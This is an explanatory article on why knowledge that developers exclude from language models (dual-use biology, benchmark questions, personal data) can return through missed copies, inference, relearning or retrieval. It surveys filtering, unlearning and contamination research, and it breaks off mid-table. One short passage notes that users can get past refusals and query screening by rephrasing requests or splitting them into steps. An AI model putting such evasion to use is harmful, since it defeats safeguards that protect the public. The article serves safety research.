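# How knowledge excluded from an AI model gets back in

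## What it means to keep knowledge out of a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous collection of text, and its developers do not want it to learn everything in it. Some of the text explains how to make a virus more infectious. Some of it may be questions a developer plans to test the model on, or personal details that someone has asked to have deleted. Exclusion is any deliberate attempt to make a model lack such knowledge, before, during or after training. It often works only in part, because the knowledge can return, for example through a copy that a filter missed or a web search made long after training ended.

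### How a model comes to hold a fact

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives long stretches of text and computes, at each point, how likely every possible next token is. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody enters facts into the model one by one. Saying that a model knows the capital of France is shorthand for saying that its weights make "Paris" a likely continuation of a sentence such as "The capital of France is".

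Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, and it changes the same weights. The context is the text given to the model while someone uses it, including the question, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the software has added. The context does not change the weights.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts to track how a model learns and forgets. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added passages on imaginary subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one condition, they trained the model on the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each repetition made the correct completions more probable almost at once, but the gain faded as training continued on other text.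 On this account, a fact stays in the weights if it appears in training often enough to offset the forgetting.

Frequency does predict recall well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), another study of OLMo, found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that the model would recall it. It is less clear how much varied wording adds. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li raised a model's memory of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6% by adding paraphrases, whereas Chang and colleagues found that their model ended at a similar level whether the passages were identical or paraphrased.

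According to research surveyed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn that B is A. Models handle such reversals much better when the fact is in their context, so the context is an easy place to supply knowledge the weights lack.

### Why developers exclude knowledge

One reason to keep knowledge out of a model is to prevent misuse. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, whose weights outsiders can download, run and alter. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards successful outputs. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software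 flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The reduction was modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor.

Developers also keep knowledge out of a model so that they can test it fairly. By late 2025, leading models scored above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained on those questions and their answers could reach such a score by recall, and no one could tell from the score alone. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of held-out material in training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the reasons why common tests give limited insight into what models can do in practice.

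Other people may also have claims on the data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, though that interpretation is still debated (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Deleting a whole model because one person asked would be extreme, since it also learned from thousands of others. Copyright raises a similar problem, because a rights holder may want pictures of Spiderman removed from an image generator that also learned from millions of other pictures.

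### Four ways to exclude it

Filtering removes unwanted text before training. Document filtering drops whole texts, and token filtering drops only the words that carry the unwanted content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test how well document filtering keeps out dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats and showed no apparent loss of general abilities. The drawback is that a developer who wants one model with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for everyone else needs two training runs.

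A developer can also train the model on the risky text and control where in the network that knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. The latest version, GRAM, comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) and adds a few units for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the algorithm adjusts the virology units and mostly leaves the general weights alone. Deleting those units later removes the model's knowledge of virology. In models with 800 million weights, this method removed four technical subjects nearly as well as never training on them, and one training run gave sixteen possible combinations of subjects. It worked better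 than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, because unlabelled virology text still changed the virology units more than the others. The researchers tested how well the models predicted text, but not what a person could do with them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

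Unlearning begins once training is over. The developer specifies a forget set, the material whose effect on the model should be removed, and a retain set, the material whose effect should stay, and then changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Success is judged by comparison with a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard", and that its cost, prohibitive for today's largest models, drives the search for shortcuts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that many papers skip the comparison and count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. A model that was never trained on the forget set would still get some answers partly right from its other knowledge, so a model that gets none right has also missed the standard.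 A model can also miss the standard by forgetting too little. If a developer has to remove a collection of unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics, the model may fail on those exact problems and still keep much of the general skill it gained from them.

Many unlearning and filtering experiments report their results on a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test to measure hazardous knowledge and compare methods of removing that knowledge. The first release had 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the paper's conference version had 3,668. Specialists wrote the questions to cover the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and neighbouring topics, without including that knowledge itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would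 need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they set aside every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

Withholding a test set is a narrower kind of exclusion, because the developer wants the model to know the subject, such as organic chemistry, without having seen the test questions. Test makers can keep the questions off the public web, or add a canary string to the files they release. This is a unique marker that lets developers recognise the files and filter them out. Li and colleagues made WMDP public because developers kept their own tests of hazardous capabilities private, which held back outside research. However, a public test can end up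 in training data.

### Not in the data, not in the weights, not within reach

A developer who reports success with one of these methods may mean that the material was not in the training data, that the knowledge is not in the model's weights, or that the system cannot obtain the knowledge. A system is the model together with the software around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system with web access, and GPT-5 is one of the models it uses. People often confuse these three claims. An invented fact helps to distinguish them: the capital of Quellin is Dorvash.

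Suppose a filter removes every sentence that names Dorvash as the capital of Quellin. If the training text still includes a report of Quellin's parliament voting in Dorvash and a list of the embassies there, a model trained on it may well complete "The capital of Quellin is" with "Dorvash". Similarly, Bogen and colleagues say that an image generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him. To filter out the hints as well, someone has to decide what counts as a hint, which is a question of policy. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not know that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

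Even if the filter catches every hint and the weights hold nothing about Dorvash, the model can still answer questions about it correctly when a user pastes in a page from an atlas or the system runs a web search. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking their filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the context, the models did well on material they had never learned.

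The claim that the system cannot obtain the fact holds only while the model has no search tool or helpful document and nobody trains it further. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control whether these conditions change. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. For example, if Dorvash came up once, early in pretraining, the fact was in the data but may have left no usable trace in the weights, given how quickly the gains faded in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

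A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. A developer can train a model to refuse every question about Quellin, and "Dorvash" will still be in its weights. Roland and colleagues describe refusals, and the programs that screen for dangerous queries, as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". Users can sometimes get past these layers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

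Even when a model isn't withholding an answer, its failure to give one is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model 1,000 made-up capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Tested on 300 of them, the model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time. When the prompt read "- Capital of X:", it got none right, and four times as much training on the same sentences did not help. Yet the facts were in the weights, because accuracy on the failing prompt rose to 96.3% when the researchers replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar sentence produces. A tester who had tried only the failing prompt would have concluded that the model had never learned the capitals.

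The claim a developer needs to make depends on why the knowledge was excluded. A deletion request concerns a person's data and its effect on the weights. Bogen and colleagues observe that it may have nothing to do with whether the model's outputs mention that person. For preventing misuse, the system's possible outputs ultimately matter, because an attacker can use an answer regardless of its source. Researchers disagree along similar lines about the word "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would use it only when a model matches the retrained reference model, while *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues for guarantees about outputs, because a model can be very close to the retrained one and still behave differently. The retrained model seems the right standard for deletion requests, but it is much less useful for weapons knowledge, because it might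 itself derive the answer from the remaining data.

The table below lists the ways excluded knowledge gets back into a model. "Data" covers text from pretraining and any later training.

| Route back | What happens | Where the knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|
| Missed copies | A duplicate, paraphrase or fragment gets past the filter | Data |
| Inference | The model pieces the fact together from related material | Data, or context if the clues are there |
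| Relearning | Further training revives what unlearning had suppressed | Weights, which still held traces of it |
| Training on the missing subject | Someone fine-tunes a filtered model on the excluded material | Data |
| Distillation | A student model imitates a teacher that has the knowledge | Data, as the teacher's outputs |
| Synthetic data | Text written by another model carries the excluded content | Data |
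| Search, retrieval and memory | The system fetches the material while someone is using it | Context |

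## Copies, paraphrases and fragments that filters miss

GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, learned some French from a collection of English web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the collection in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gathered pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, and removed pages that were not in English. After cleaning, the collection contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

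Some of the English pages in GPT-2's training data contained French. On one, a writer says he is not the cleverest man in the world and adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", with a translation in brackets. On another, a news report quotes a politician's deleted post in French and then gives the English. A filter that sorts whole pages by language will keep both, because almost every word on them is English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports only about 10 MB of French in the data, or one part in 4,000. Yet GPT-2 could translate a little when its context included a few pairs of matching English and French sentences. It probably helped that many of the French phrases came with translations.

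The researchers had a similar problem with one of their tests. They had left every Wikipedia article out of the training data because many tests draw on Wikipedia, but they still found Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book* there, one of the books behind a reading test they wanted to use. They therefore reported scores on a different part of that test.

### How a document filter sorts the text

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for their *Deep Ignorance* models has two stages, a keyword list and a classifier. To make the list, they took 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of threat-related biology. They had a language model pick out from them scientific terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text, and kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses", "immunodeficient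 mice" and "phage library". A program searches every document for these terms, and any document with fewer than two goes straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents did.

The other documents can go on to the classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to score how likely a text is to contain the unwanted biology. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can also appear in a lecture or a news story, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too. The classifier reads a long document in pieces, and the filter drops the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

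O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged. In their strictest setting, they left it out and dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When they used the classifier and dropped only documents that scored above 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%. In their main experiments with the classifier, they set the threshold at about 0.01 because they preferred losing harmless text to letting threat-related text through. At that setting, the filter removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

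Filtering takes little compute compared with training. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to one model's training compute, and about half of that went to writing extra examples for the classifier.

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted texts that it catches, and its precision is the share of the texts it removes that are unwanted. On labelled documents held back for testing, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision was 44% when the test included web pages, partly because the list had already flagged all of those pages. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall or precision on the training data itself, because that would have required labelling a very large number of pages. They argue that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models did so badly on WMDP.

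That argument works better for one question format than for the other. When the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the strictest filter cut accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about chance. When the model saw all four choices together, accuracy fell only from 43.0% to 35.4%. The ten points above chance could come from text that the filter missed, or from heuristics that help a model pick the right option without knowing the subject.

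In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with no keyword stage before it. They then trained models from scratch with and without the high-scoring documents. Removing those documents lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. By the same calculation, the strictest filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 42% of the lead when the answer choices were visible and all of it when they were not. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models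 and different sets of questions.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and badly in use. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which they prompted with a description of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they combined it with the small model. The combined filter slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real web pages were too different. A filter's 98% recall on journal papers may likewise be a poor guide to its recall on forum posts.

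### How small misses add up

A filter that catches nearly every unwanted text can still let through a fact that many texts contain. Suppose that it catches each text with probability r, and that the fact appears in k texts, which it catches or misses independently of one another. The probability that it catches all of them is r multiplied by itself k times, so the probability that at least one gets through is

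1 − r^k

With r = 0.99 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.605, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of texts caught | Fact in 10 texts | Fact in 50 texts | Fact in 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Chang and colleagues observed that models forget, so a fact that gets through in one text may not stay in the weights. The average number of surviving texts, k(1 − r), is therefore as important as the chance that any survive. For 50 texts and a recall of 99%, the average is half a text. Such a filter makes every fact a hundred times rarer, which may be enough to keep out an obscure laboratory detail, but about 1,000 pages would still get through for a fact found on 100,000.

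The formula also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which isn't true of texts that share their wording. Suppose the 50 texts are the same paragraph on 50 websites. A filter that looks only at the words will treat them all alike, so the chance that any get through drops from 39% to 1%. But if one gets through, all 50 do, and the model sees the fact often enough to learn it. On average, half a text gets through in both cases. With five wordings of ten copies each, the chance is about 5%, and all ten copies of any wording that the filter misses get through. Developers can limit this by removing duplicates before they filter, and O'Brien and colleagues started from a collection that others had already deduplicated. The remaining text mostly varies in wording, so the table is a better guide to it.

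A single recall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of text. Suppose a fact appears in 40 journal papers and 10 forum posts, and the filter catches 99% of such papers but only 80% of such posts. The chance that at least one copy gets through is then 93%, whereas a developer who had measured recall only on papers, and assumed it was the same for posts, would have expected 39%.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give some idea of how this affects the model. Using the keyword list alone, instead of the list and the classifier together, lowered accuracy on the harder biology format from 25.7% to 24.4% and the average on general tests from 57.4% to 55.5%. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on the general tests. Differences this small may be noise. The loss would probably be greater for people using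 the model for ordinary biology or medicine, since biomedical and public health papers were common among the documents the filter removed.

### Removing words instead of pages

A document filter could have kept French out of GPT-2 only by deleting every English page that contained a French phrase. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, later co-wrote *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which cites the French phrases as a reason to filter individual tokens. The models in the study were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the forget set was medical text as a stand-in. The models were supposed to stay good at everything else, including biology.

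The method needs a label for every token, and the right label depends on the context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. To produce labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked out 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marking to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it would cover all of a phrase like "insert the catheter", not only the last word. Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text on both sides of each token.

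There are two ways to filter the labeled tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not train on predicting them. In the sentence "The doctor inserted the catheter and then went to lunch", it would see "catheter" but learn to predict only the words around the medical phrase. The sentence stays coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from seeing where the word occurs. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the word, but the gaps may make the remaining text harder to learn from.

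Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by comparing the compute a filtered model had used with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token filtering had used more than 7,000 times as much compute, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. In a separate comparison on smaller models, they varied how much text each method removed. When both methods damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering did less damage to the prediction of biology papers.

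The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how well a model predicts text, which loss masking in particular directly affects, so it is less decisive than it sounds. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and other subjects outside biology, but token filtering caused a slight loss in biology. They often answered ordinary health questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering also made these answers worse, but by less than token filtering did. Token filtering also held up better than document filtering against later fine-tuning on medical text.

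Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion. Rathi and Radford are careful about extending this trend. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, so filtering would become less effective at some larger size. Experiments on models this small can't rule that out, and the survival arithmetic makes it a concern because some examples will nearly always remain.

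Labelling errors make filtering much less effective. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the slowdown much smaller, though further errors mattered less once the classifier was already bad. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removed far more text, and training a larger model on what was left. This works because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, the models became worse at predicting text of every kind. Removable modules, like those of Roland and colleagues, are another way to deal with labelling errors.

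The labels used to train a filter can be fairly crude. In one test, Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, and a classifier trained on these labels filtered almost as well as one trained on precise labels. In another, they trained a larger classifier on labels from a weak one, and it outperformed the weak one when the labels were for tokens, but not when they were for documents. These results are encouraging for subjects where expert labels are scarce.

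Medicine may be an easy case, though, because much of its vocabulary is specific to the field. The classifier also looks for tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens that make a model better at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge, and a filter of this kind would leave it in.

### Test questions in other words

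Developers who want to keep a test out of the training data usually search for its wording. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. A paraphrase of a test question can easily contain neither kind of match. Researchers call the presence of such paraphrases in training data soft contamination.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with early work on the problem in 2023. Yang's team searched public training collections for reworded test items and fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on them. The models' scores on those items rose, and the usual searches missed the rewording.

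Spiesberger and colleagues looked for the same thing in the training data of Olmo 3, a recent model in the OLMo series. They computed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, for all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 GB in total. For each test question, they took candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the closest embeddings, and a language model decided whether each was a duplicate. A text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test question. They compared the language model's decisions with their own on 190 pairs. The language model seldom mistook an unrelated text for a duplicate but missed a fair number of real ones, so their counts are probably too low.

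The developers of Olmo 3 had searched its training data for test questions and removed those they found. Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder programming puzzles. They ran the developers' search and several others on the duplicates they had confirmed, and none caught more than 6.5% of them. All the searches together caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of those for MBPP. Exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, had also got into the data for one of the last stages of training. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

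Their definition of contamination is broad, and a narrower one might not cover all of this. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and their example of a duplicate is code that does this in a different way. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had learned it from a textbook would not be cheating. A developer who kept every such text out of the training data would have to leave out much of the introductory programming material on the web. For a test of basic skills, then, a count of 100% mostly shows that the test covers common tasks. The same count is more troubling for a test meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

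Spiesberger and colleagues then estimated how common duplicates are and how they affect scores. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP question, about 40% were duplicates, so any one question had about 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. They reproduced this rate with MuSR, a test of reasoning about written stories. They wrote four new versions of each of 125 questions and substituted these 500 texts for 500 of the examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set of 10,000. The other 125 questions had no duplicates in the set.

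Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights were trained on this mixture for ten passes. On the questions without duplicates, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than when trained on ordinary examples alone. Learning from reworded versions of some questions had helped them with the rest of the test. Olmo 3 showed no difference at the fifth pass, and part of its final gain arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The other two models, both from the Qwen family, already showed a clear gain at the fifth pass.

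The rate is harder to apply to other tests. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very common online, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The experiment shows how duplicates at that rate would affect a reasoning test, but not that any reasoning test has that many. However, the researchers think the true rate is likely to be higher in the data of commercial developers, who now often have models rewrite training texts on purpose.

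To test whether practice on similar material could explain the higher scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to the test questions. On MuSR, the model scored 65% to 69%, compared with 66% before fine-tuning and about 86% to 88% after training on duplicates. Similar texts did not noticeably help with the programming test MBPP either, and they made the model worse at ZebraLogic. This is good evidence that a shared topic isn't enough to raise scores. The evidence is weaker for MuSR than for MBPP, because the highest similarity between any text in the data and a MuSR question was only about 0.4, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

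It is also unclear how narrow the gains were. Training on MuSR duplicates did not improve Olmo 3's score on a related test made of detective stories, but the model was barely above guessing on that test beforehand, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. After training on MBPP duplicates, the score on a second programming test rose from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have become better at programming and not only at MBPP. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped even with ZebraLogic itself.

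### Canary strings

A canary string is a marker meant to let developers filter out a test without searching for its wording. The one in BIG-bench, a collection of tests from 2022, is a long run of letters and digits. According to the online post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later tests included the BIG-bench string in their own markers so that a developer who filtered for the original would remove those tests too.

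A canary string protects only the document it is in. It usually sits at the top of a file or in a comment, apart from the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum has no reason to copy the string, and a website that republishes the test as a table of questions and answers may leave it out. The post gives the example of ornithologists discussing the answer to a test question about hummingbirds, which would reveal the answer with no canary string to mark it.

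There is good evidence that documents containing the string have also ended up in training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, models that can recite the BIG-bench string include GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The string is too long to guess, so a model that produces it without a search tool must have learned it in training. But it may have learned it from blog posts about canaries that quote the string, rather than from the tests. There is more direct evidence that GPT-4 was trained on some of the tests. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes an experiment on 19 BIG-bench tasks in which the base model, before fine-tuning into a chatbot, reproduced large parts of the code for four of them.

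*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google has chosen to search for the text of test questions instead of filtering for canaries. Its author considers this weaker, because Google can search only for tests it has thought of, while a canary would also catch the others. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini argues in a reply to the post that searching for text is stronger, since it should find the hummingbird question with or without a string. That seems right for exact quotations, but the results on Olmo 3 suggest that the search would miss most rewordings. A canary would catch those only if the string happened to be on the same page. The person who replied would prefer to use both methods.

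## Inferring the missing facts from what was left in

Even if a filter removes every copy and paraphrase of a fact, a model may still learn it, because the remaining texts may together imply it. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model uses something from its training that is not in its context. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, after fine-tuning a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One of these was Pangolin, described as speaking German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

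Some missing facts take one step to deduce. If one text says that Mary works at Acme and another says that Acme is in Springfield, then Mary works in Springfield. Other facts appear only as a pattern across many texts, just as it takes many flips to show that a coin is biased. A model might also use its general competence to work out a skill that a developer wanted to exclude. A good programmer who has never heard of the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text, might still invent something like it.

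### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can find a hidden pattern and put it into words. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from known cities. In one training example, City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not infer its location from a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real ones.

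Each training run used 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per hidden city, and none included a question about which city it was. Over ten runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its context instead of being fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the cities during training, not by recalling distances when questioned.

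The ability was much weaker on other tasks. From single pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 learned to write down simple functions such as x + 14, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It also did poorly when the examples came from a mix of two unnamed functions. Another task was to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. GPT-3.5's answers were often wrong, although the probabilities it gave were skewed in the right direction in 22 of 24 runs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that were given to both.

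The training sets also contained only clues, whereas in pretraining the clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant texts. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. Their result is still a reason to distrust loss masking, which leaves the unwanted words in the text.

Later experiments found that models learned other things that no training example stated. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several by Betley and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure, and one trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in that century. But Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that the mechanism behind correct inferences also produces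 false ones, by linking things that have no causal connection.

### Chaining separate facts

Models have had surprising trouble with deduction, which looks easier than finding a pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts and, when allowed to reason in writing, usually gave the birthplace of Russ's spouse. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included 450 worked examples of such questions about other people.

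Without written reasoning, the models succeeded if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, and often succeeded if one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned from fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The failures without written reasoning should reassure developers little, since most users can ask the model to think step by step.

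Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced much of this weakness to the way fine-tuning stores a fact. Fine-tuning teaches the model which word to output, mostly by changing its last layers, but the next step of a deduction has to read the fact in the middle layers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered 51% to 54% of two-step questions correctly from their own knowledge, but only about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning had changed the first fact. With a training method that also adjusted the middle layers, they answered 62% to 71% correctly. The weakness therefore seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning, so it is little evidence of how well models can reason from facts that a filter leaves in the pretraining data.

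Newer models are better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. The online post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Of two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Larger models also do better. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which accuracy at deducing things from training data rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

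Models do not always deduce what they could, however. *Behemoth* (2026), a test of unlearning on invented data, trained models on facts like Mary's employer, the employer's location and Mary's home town, some of which could be deduced from others. A model could store facts about a third fewer people when the data included these implied facts, although deducing them would have taken almost no extra space. It had apparently memorised many of them separately. A deducible fact can therefore be both memorised and implied by other memorised facts, and unlearning has to deal with both.

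### Everything that implies a fact

To exclude a deducible fact, a developer must also break every set of facts that implies it, by removing at least one fact from each set. This is the deductive closure problem. The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that follows from it under given rules. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

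k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K is everything the model knew, U is what the method removed, R is the set of rules and Ω is the deductive closure. In other words, k must not follow from the remaining facts.

A small family, extended from an example by Wu and colleagues, shows how much this can involve. Camila and Xavier are married and have two children, Nora and Wyatt. The developer wants the model not to know that Camila is Wyatt's mother. The model also knows five other facts:

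- Camila and Xavier are married.
- Xavier is Wyatt's father.
- Xavier is Nora's father.
- Camila is Nora's mother.
- Nora and Wyatt are siblings.

This example assumes that parents are always married to each other and nobody marries twice, so siblings share both parents. The target fact, that Camila is Wyatt's mother, then follows if Camila is married to Xavier and Xavier is Wyatt's father. It also follows if Camila is Nora's mother and Nora and Wyatt are siblings. The developer must remove at least one fact from each pair, but not every choice works.

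| Removed along with the target | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|
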